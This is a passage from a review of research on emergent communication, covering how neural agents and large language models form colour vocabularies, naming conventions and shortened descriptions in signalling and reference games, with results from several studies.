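Agents whose only objective was to pick the right object did so most often, but their names for objects were very unlike English. The closest match to English came from weights of 0.005 for utility, 0.98 for informativeness and 0.015 for simplicity. Gualdoni and colleagues conclude that informativeness is the main driver of human-like vocabularies but that all three pressures matter. The weights exaggerate the differences in importance between the pressures, because the three quantities have different units. A weight of about 0.02 on simplicity greatly shrank the vocabulary.

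The evidence is strongest for combining informativeness with simplicity, which cut the vocabulary from well over a thousand words too many to nearly the right size. The words' meanings improved less, from 0.60 to 0.55. The researchers also chose these weights because they fitted English best. The comparison with the three extremes doesn't show how much the tiny weight on utility contributed.

The agents whose vocabulary best matched English also succeeded in context less often than agents trained on utility or informativeness alone. People have the same difficulty with only one word, but they can add words, as the speakers in Monroe and colleagues' colour game did. Agents limited to one signal have to put every useful distinction into the vocabulary, which may push their categories away from human ones.

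### What communication does to English colour words

Some researchers start with human words and study how communication changes them. In *NeLLCom-Lex*, Zhang, Ürker and colleagues (2025) first taught networks English colour words using about 12,400 successful one-word descriptions from Monroe and colleagues' data. The networks then played a similar game with each other, choosing a word to pick out one of three colours.

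Speakers who saw all three colours learned to use narrower words when the colours were similar, such as "olive" where "green" would have been ambiguous. They did this without explicit recursion, though the effect was about a quarter as strong as in people. Speakers who saw only the target didn't adapt. Communication also enlarged the vocabulary. Agents who saw the context used about 13 words after learning from people and about 35 after playing the game, compared with 49 in the human data.

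But the words drifted away from their English meanings. One agent called a greyish green "olive" before the game and "purple" afterwards. In a follow-up, *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context*, Zhang, Ürker and colleagues (2026) examined the shapes of the categories. For each word, they found the smallest convex region containing all the colours agents used it for, and measured the share of that region the word covered. A perfectly convex category scores 1.

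| Training | Success | Average convexity |
|---|---|---|
| English examples only | 87% | 0.60 |
| Examples, then games with one listener | 94% | 0.24 |
| Examples, then games with 5 listeners | 93% | 0.28 |
| Examples, then games with 30 listeners | 92% | 0.31 |
| More examples of rare words, then games with 30 listeners | 92% | 0.37 |

The human data score 0.32 on this measure. Playing the game made agents more successful and their categories less convex. Larger vocabularies are harder to keep convex, but that explains only part of the drop. Agents with extra examples of rare words had about 29 words both before and after playing with 30 listeners, yet their convexity fell from 0.60 to 0.37.

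The theory of discrimination helps to explain the result. The game rewards only picking the exact target, so two distant colours can share a word without causing many errors if they rarely appear together. A speaker and listener who always play together can also get used to odd meanings that nobody else would understand. Zhang and colleagues expected a variety of listeners to discourage this, since each listener had learned English separately. Convexity rose with the number of listeners, but the total amount of practice was the same, so a speaker with 30 listeners spent only a thirtieth as long with each as a speaker with one listener did. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of variety from that of having less time to develop private meanings.

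Without extra examples of rare words, the average distance between the agents' prototypes and the English ones rose from 40 units with one listener to 49 with 30 listeners. Categories can become more compact while moving to a different part of the colour space.

### Adding reasoning after the signals have emerged

Even if agents can learn to communicate without reasoning about each other, reasoning might help them use what they have learned. Kang, Wang and de Melo (2020), in *Incorporating Pragmatic Reasoning Communication into Emergent Language*, trained two networks to pick one of two objects, which varied in colour, shape and position. The code that emerged mainly described colour. It worked well unless the two objects had the same or similar colours, which happened in about a fifth of the test cases. They then kept the networks fixed and added different kinds of reasoning.

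| Reasoning during the test | Success overall | Success with similar colours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.1% | 53.0% |
| RSA, two rounds | 90.9% | 54.0% |
| Iterated best response, two rounds | 95.5% | 80.6% |
| Search for an equilibrium | 98.8% | 94.0% |

The last method lists the combinations of strategies that would let both objects be understood. If several work equally well, the speaker looks for a message that refers to the same object in all of them. With such reasoning, agents could use distinctions that the code contained but that they normally left unused. For example, speakers normally sent the same message for yellow and white objects, but when they reasoned, they used a slightly different message for some of the white ones.

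RSA may have helped so little because Kang and colleagues set α to 1, while iterated best response corresponds to an infinite α. They didn't report values in between, so the result doesn't show that RSA in general is ineffective.

The gains also depend on each agent having a very accurate model of its partner. In the main test, each agent reasoned with an exact copy of the other's network. When the agents instead used models that they had learned by observing each other, success with similar colours fell from 80.6 to 68.6 per cent for iterated best response and from 94.0 to 69.9 per cent for the search for an equilibrium. The learned models were about 97 per cent similar to the real partners, so small errors were enough to cause these drops.

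Agents can get the benefits of RSA without carrying out its recursion. In *Scalable pragmatic communication via self-supervision*, Hu, Levy and Zaslavsky (2021) trained networks by gradient descent to maximise G, the quantity that RSA increases. In Monroe and colleagues' colour game, the trained listeners interpreted people's descriptions correctly 87.4 per cent of the time, compared with 87.3 per cent for ordinary RSA and 83.4 per cent without pragmatic reasoning. Because the lexicon came from human data, the study shows how networks can learn to reason with existing words but not how a vocabulary emerges.

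### Understanding everyone without speaking alike

Most of these experiments involve one speaker and one listener, which makes it hard to tell successful communication from agreement on a vocabulary. In a larger group, speakers can always be understood without agreeing on any words. For example, if one speaker uses words a and b for meanings 1 and 2, another uses c and d for the same meanings, and every listener has learned all four words, then the listeners will always understand both speakers.

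*Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in populations of ten networks with a vocabulary of 100 symbols. In each round, two networks saw the same set of images or colours, and one had to indicate the target with a single symbol. The researchers measured agreement as the probability that two networks would choose the same symbol in the same situation. The table shows the results after two million rounds.

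| Population | Faces: success | Faces: agreement | Colours: success | Colours: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents switch roles and imitate | 97% | 83% | 99% | 93% |
| Agents switch roles but don't imitate | 99% | 68% | 100% | 76% |
| Half always speak, half always listen | 89% | 14% | 97% | 6% |

With fixed roles, speakers relied on different symbols and listeners learned to understand them all. A population can therefore have high success without a shared convention. The lower success of populations with fixed roles doesn't explain their lower agreement. When the researchers trained both kinds of population to 95 per cent success with faces, agreement was 74 per cent among agents who switched roles and imitated, and 16 per cent among those with fixed roles.

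Switching roles matters because each agent uses the same network to speak and to listen, so learning to understand a symbol also makes the agent more likely to use it. Speakers that never listen aren't pushed to become more alike in this way, because their training depends only on whether listeners understand them. Imitation, in which listeners also learn to choose the symbol they have just heard, adds to the effect of switching roles but can't replace it. When Toquebiau and colleagues added imitation to populations with fixed roles, agreement on faces rose only from 14 to 19 per cent.

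The agents also had something close to pragmatic reasoning built in. A speaker scores each symbol by

similarity to the target − log Σ exp(similarity to each other candidate)

This equals the log-odds that the speaker would pick the target if it heard the symbol. The speaker thus uses itself as a model of the listener, much as an RSA speaker uses the literal listener. When Toquebiau and colleagues removed the comparison with the other candidates, success fell from 97 per cent to 38 per cent with faces and to 10 per cent with photographs of everyday scenes, which is chance level with ten candidates. With three colours, it fell less, to 85 per cent. Agents may need little pragmatic reasoning to develop efficient colour words, but in this game considering the alternatives made a large difference to whether they learned to communicate.

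Population size alone did not prevent agreement. With another set of photographs, populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents all reached about 92 per cent agreement when each agent had the same amount of practice, while success fell from 99 to 96 per cent. Changing partners often and learning from every exchange helped. Agents who stayed with one partner for many rounds became less successful with the rest of the population.

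Among populations that communicate equally well, newcomers also learn faster where the vocabulary is more widely shared. Toquebiau and colleagues added a newcomer to populations of 100 agents that already understood each other 95 per cent of the time. The newcomer needed about 10,000 exchanges to understand the others equally well in populations that had learned without imitation, where agents agreed less. It needed fewer than 5,000 in the populations with the strongest imitation, because there were fewer symbols to learn and agents used them more consistently.

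## Do large language models form conventions with each other and with people?

Large language models learn to predict text from vast amounts of human writing, so they start a signalling game with a human vocabulary. In most experiments, the game doesn't change the model, which adapts only by using a record of earlier exchanges in its prompt, the text it receives before it answers. Researchers call this in-context learning.

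Forming a convention could mean settling on one of several equally good names, shortening a description as a partner gets used to it, or building a vocabulary from signals that have no meaning at first. A language model that does one of these well may do another badly.

### Settling on a name

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, used a naming game in which two randomly chosen agents each pick a name from the same list. Each agent gains 100 points if the names match and loses 50 if they don't. The prompt includes the agent's last five interactions, but not the fact that the agent belongs to a larger population.

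Populations of 24 agents chose among ten letters. Populations of Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B or Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents agreed on one letter within about 15 rounds, while those of Llama 2 70B agents took longer. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested twelve models, and every model that reached agreement did so at least twice as fast as the simple simulated agents of the classical naming game.

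Some letters became the convention much more often than others, even though any letter would have worked equally well. When the list contained the whole alphabet, this was because agents overwhelmingly chose "A" from the start. But a bias can also appear during play. With an empty memory, Llama 3.1 chose M over Q 50.8 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. It then nearly always repeated a letter that had worked and switched after a failure. After two failures in a row, it chose M 85 per cent of the time if it had played M and then Q, and 55 per cent of the time if it had played Q and then M. Those figures add up to 140, but they would add up to 100 if the model treated the letters alike. This bias was enough to tip whole populations towards M, although testing a single agent before the game would not reveal it.

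Ashery and colleagues also tested how easily a minority can overturn an established name. They added agents who always used the other name. The smallest share of these agents that converted everyone else ranged from 2 per cent for Llama 3, or one agent in a population of 48, to 67 per cent for Llama 2. Names that a model favoured were harder to overturn. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the name they disfavoured even when no agents were committed to the other one. Ashery and colleagues cite a similar experiment with people in which the threshold was about 25 per cent. The 2026 benchmark yielded threshold estimates for seven of its twelve models, and none fell within its human range of 21 to 25 per cent.

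If the bias is strong enough, the result may no longer be a convention. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) discusses a study by Flint and colleagues, who recorded how likely a model was to choose each of two words given each possible memory, then used these probabilities to simulate large populations. The models were Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4, according to *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026). Above a certain size, every population that reached agreement chose the same word. This threshold ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words.

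*In Search of Machine Normativity* concludes that such a regularity is no longer a norm, because repeating the process never gives a different result. Lewis's definition is more lenient, requiring that people would also follow an alternative if everyone else did. In some of Flint and colleagues' cases, the other word was stable too. Those regularities could still be conventions in Lewis's sense, but they are less arbitrary if arbitrariness depends on how likely each solution is to emerge.

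### Agreement without a reason to agree

Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is the Influencer?*, removed the points. Their prompt lists three meaningless labels for the agent to choose from and the last 20 labels it has heard. The prompt doesn't mention a reward or a goal of agreement, but populations still came to agree.

The researchers also mixed a large, a medium and a small model from the same family, and began by filling each model's memory with its own label. In all seven families, including GPT-5, Claude 5 and Gemini, the strongest model's label won most often. In populations with only two models, the larger one's label won 81 per cent of the time for Claude 5 and 67 per cent for GPT-5. When the researchers mixed models of similar size from different families, none had a clear advantage.

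Minegishi and colleagues explain this by how strongly a model amplifies the majority in its memory. If *x*ₖ is the average probability that agents say label *k*, and *w*ₖ is the strength of the model that started with it, they describe the population by

dxₖ/dt = xₖ · (wₖxₖ − Σ wₗxₗ²)

where the sum covers all the labels. This is the replicator dynamics, with *w*ₖ*x*ₖ as a label's payoff. A label spreads faster if it is already common and if a strong model brought it. For the three Gemma 4 models, the estimated strengths were 3.44, 3.19 and 2.52, from largest to smallest, and the largest model's label won 78 per cent of the time. The equation's predictions of how the population would change from one round to the next correlated with the actual changes at 0.65, so it captures the general direction but misses much of the detail.

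The amplification resembles RSA reasoning with α above 1, but an agent can amplify without thinking about a listener. Because text tends to continue as it began, a model trained to predict text could learn to repeat whatever is most common in its prompt, which would be enough to produce agreement in this game. It may also explain much of what Ashery and colleagues found, since repeating a name after a success and switching after a failure doesn't require recursive reasoning either.

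### Teaching models to be brief

When people repeatedly describe the same things to a partner, their descriptions get shorter. Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, tested whether models do the same in a game without pictures. The speaker had to describe one of four everyday items, such as a dustpan, without using its name. Each item came up six times, and GPT-4o mini was the listener. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B failed to form conventions. Their messages often got longer and kept including new words. Instructions and examples in the prompt helped little.

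The researchers then gave Gemma and Llama additional training on 2,000 television scripts. They found places where a character mentioned something again in fewer words, and trained the models to prefer the shorter phrase to a repeat of the original. Other examples taught the models to keep the first mention long, since a listener can't be expected to know a short name yet. After this training, Gemma's messages shrank by 26 per cent over the course of a game, from 42 to 31 characters, and Llama's by 14 per cent.

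People still did better, ending with descriptions of about 17 characters. This figure excludes the 35.5 per cent of participants who kept changing their descriptions, some of whom had misunderstood the instructions. The trained models learned to be brief by imitating people. People are brief to save effort while still being understood, but Hua and colleagues acknowledge that the models had no awareness of this reason.

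Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, built those two reasons into the training. Their speaker, based on Gemma 3 12B, practised with another model as the listener. Each turn had four steps:

1. The speaker produces four descriptions of the target picture.
2. The listener, who has seen the earlier turns, guesses a picture from each description.
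3. The program picks out the shortest description that succeeded.
4. Training makes the speaker more likely to produce this description than any that was longer or that failed.

If the listener understands "man in a red shirt with a kite" and "red shirt", but not "man" or "kite", the speaker learns to prefer "red shirt" to the other three. RSA speakers also weigh success against effort, but they calculate the trade-off each time they choose a word, whereas this speaker learns it during training.

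Although the training never rewards a description for being shorter than an earlier one, the speaker can learn to shorten its descriptions because a listener who remembers earlier turns understands shorter messages. In games with human listeners, the speaker's messages became 41 per cent shorter for photographs and 29 per cent shorter for tangrams, while listeners' success rose by 16 and 27 per cent respectively. A speaker trained only to succeed produced messages that grew 7 per cent longer. When a speaker was trained only to be brief, its listener, GPT-5 mini, guessed almost at random.

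These games contained no examples of people shortening their descriptions, so direct imitation can't explain this result, unlike the one for the television scripts. But the model's original training included plenty of human conversation, which may have made the behaviour easier to learn. The model always played the speaker, so the experiment didn't test whether it could adopt names that a person had proposed.

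### When people and models take turns

Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, let both partners speak. In October 2025 they tested GPT-5 in a game with ten tangrams, each shown five times. The last column of the table shows, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much each description's words overlapped with the pair's previous description of the same figure.

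| Pair | Success, first to last round | Words per description, first to last round | Overlap in last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% to 93% | 20 to 6 | 0.43 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% to about 99% | 58 to 56 | About 0.86 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% to about 70% | About 30 in last round | 0.30 |

The pairs of GPT-5 agents became almost perfectly accurate without shortening their descriptions, while the mixed pairs of a person and GPT-5 did worst. People and GPT-5 described the figures differently, which was part of the difficulty. In human pairs, 68 per cent of descriptions were analogies such as "the ice skater", compared with 5 per cent between GPT-5 agents, which mostly listed shapes and positions or mixed the two styles. People in mixed pairs often proposed short names that the model didn't adopt. When GPT-5 described a figure to a person, it also reused no more of its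 previous description after a success than after a failure. An agent that learned about its partner from feedback, as in the hierarchical model by Hawkins and colleagues, should have reused more of the successful descriptions.

In a second experiment, the prompt told GPT-5 to use short analogies and to shorten them as the game went on. Messages in its games with people were then as short as those between two people, and the mixed pairs did better, but they were still clearly less accurate than human pairs. Two GPT-5 agents with the same prompt were both brief and accurate. The difference in style therefore can't fully explain the mixed pairs' lower accuracy. Jones and colleagues suggest that partners also need compatible ways of interpreting the figures, which two copies of a model have from the start.

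This makes it hard to tell whether two GPT-5 agents really reach an agreement. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, from June 2026, compares 45 real pairs of GPT-5 agents with artificial pairs, made by combining turns from two different games about the same figure at a similar stage. If wording depends on what two partners have said to each other, real pairs should share more expressions. In human games, the odds that a turn contained a shared expression were almost seven times as high in real pairs as in artificial ones. With GPT-5, about 98 per cent of turns contained one in both kinds of pair. The agents succeeded in 95 per cent of rounds, apparently because they had the same training and would have described the figures similarly to any partner.

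The comparison is weaker than it looks because GPT-5's turns averaged about 59 words, compared with 7 for people, so almost any two would share some expression. Both rates were already 98 per cent, so a history between partners could add little. A game also ended as soon as an agent revealed the target's label, so each figure came up fewer than two times on average and agents had little chance to shorten its description.

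The success rate of Jones and colleagues' GPT-5 pairs rose from 56 to 99 per cent during the game, so the pairs must have learned something. Looking up earlier turns could be enough to explain the improvement. After each turn, both agents saw which figure the description had referred to. If the speaker reuses that description for the same figure and the listener finds it in the earlier turns, they succeed without reasoning about each other. Jones and colleagues leave open whether the models reason recursively or whether forming conventions doesn't require recursive reasoning.

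The results may also depend on the task. According to Jones and colleagues, Zeng and colleagues used pictures of baskets and kept the same partner as speaker throughout, and their pairs of models became less accurate over time. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

### Inventing a code

Agents cannot repeat a familiar description when the signals start with no meaning. In *From Signals to Structure*, Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026) had two GPT-5.4 mini agents play a version of Lewis's game. The eight objects were red or blue, round or square, and small or large. In each of 200 rounds, both agents saw four of the objects, and the sender indicated one with a string of two or three letters. Every agent could see the last 20 rounds. Some also had a private notebook of up to 150 words, which they rewrote after each round. The table shows average success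 in the last 50 rounds, where guessing would give 25 per cent.

| Number of possible messages | Without a notebook | With a notebook |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 54% | 54% |
| 25 | 75% | 87% |
| 64 | 58% | 76% |

Spare messages helped, as they did for Barrett's urn learners. With eight messages, agents who gave two objects the same message early in the game rarely managed to separate them later. With 64, agents without a notebook had trouble keeping track of their code. A notebook helped, but showing them 40 past rounds instead of 20 didn't. Some senders with notebooks kept reassigning messages to different objects, so what the receiver had learned was out of date. The averages come from eight runs with eight messages and only three with the other numbers of messages, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

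Agents without a notebook also relied on context. With 25 possible messages, about 62 per cent of objects shared their usual message with another object. The receiver could still choose correctly if the other object wasn't among the four in view. Context resolves an ambiguous word like "bat" in a similar way, but here the receiver needs only to rule out absent objects, without reasoning about what else the sender could have said.

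A few senders developed codes with meaningful parts. One sender's notebook, for example, used A for red, C for blue, D for circle and E for square. But most agents memorised a separate message for each object. The prompt had told senders to use the same code for the same object and different codes for different objects, so the experiment shows how well GPT-5.4 mini can carry out this strategy, but not whether it would discover it.

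Newer models can readily agree on a new word when they can build it from a language they can already use. In *KoAGE* (2026), groups of agents coined Korean words. Groups that combined GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3 Flash and Solar Pro 4 agreed on a word in 31 of 32 sessions. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3 Flash together proposed 25 of the 31 words, so some models again had much more influence than others.

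### Made-up words for similar things

Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Shared Languages*, studied a vocabulary for 27 pictures that varied in shape, colour and number. Players began with random labels for 15 of them, such as "watopo", and could change the labels as they played. The study included 15 pairs of people, 15 pairs of Llama 3 70B agents and 15 mixed pairs. The listener always chose among four pictures.

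Pairs of people raised their success rate from 52 to 80 per cent over four rounds. Llama pairs also communicated reliably but didn't improve after the first round. At the end, 62 per cent of Llama's labels were distinct, compared with 84 per cent of people's, and Llama's labels were longer. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that the other pictures in view may often have made a more specific label unnecessary.

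Mixed pairs succeeded about 66 per cent of the time, and their vocabularies were closer to those of human pairs than to those of Llama pairs, so the model may have adapted to people more than they adapted to it. These results are more encouraging than those from the tangram games with GPT-5, but here Llama received each picture as a list of features, such as "orange", so it couldn't interpret a picture differently from its partner.

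Colours allow a closer comparison with human categories. In *Evolution and compression in LLMs*, Imel and Zaslavsky (2025) used language models as the learners in Xu and colleagues' experiment, where made-up colour words pass from one generation to the next. They told the models that the items had certain "features", but not that they were colours.

Gemini 2.0, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B all started from random labels and developed vocabularies close to the efficiency frontier, mostly within about four generations. Only Gemini's vocabularies covered the full range of complexity found in human languages. The other models ended up with simpler vocabularies, perhaps because they had trouble learning from dozens of examples at once.

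Imel and Zaslavsky argue that the models weren't merely imitating their training data, since the words were new and the models hadn't been trained to be efficient. This rules out copying English colour names directly, but a model may still have learned from human text which colour codes go together and extended the new words accordingly. In a separate test of English colour naming, even the best models did badly when given CIELAB coordinates instead of the codes that computers use for screen colours. CIELAB represents human similarity judgements better, but it is probably much rarer online.

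Another test used 64 circles that varied in size and the angle of a line inside them. Gemini did poorly when the circles were given as pairs of numbers, but when they were given as pictures, its four made-up words covered increasingly compact groups of similar circles. So the tendency to group similar things isn't limited to colour, but it seems to depend on whether the model can detect the similarity in the input format.

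The models in these chains had no partner. Kouwenhoven and colleagues' players had partners, but got no reward for choosing a picture that was only similar to the correct one. So neither experiment tests whether language models would adjust a shared vocabulary to make misunderstandings less serious.
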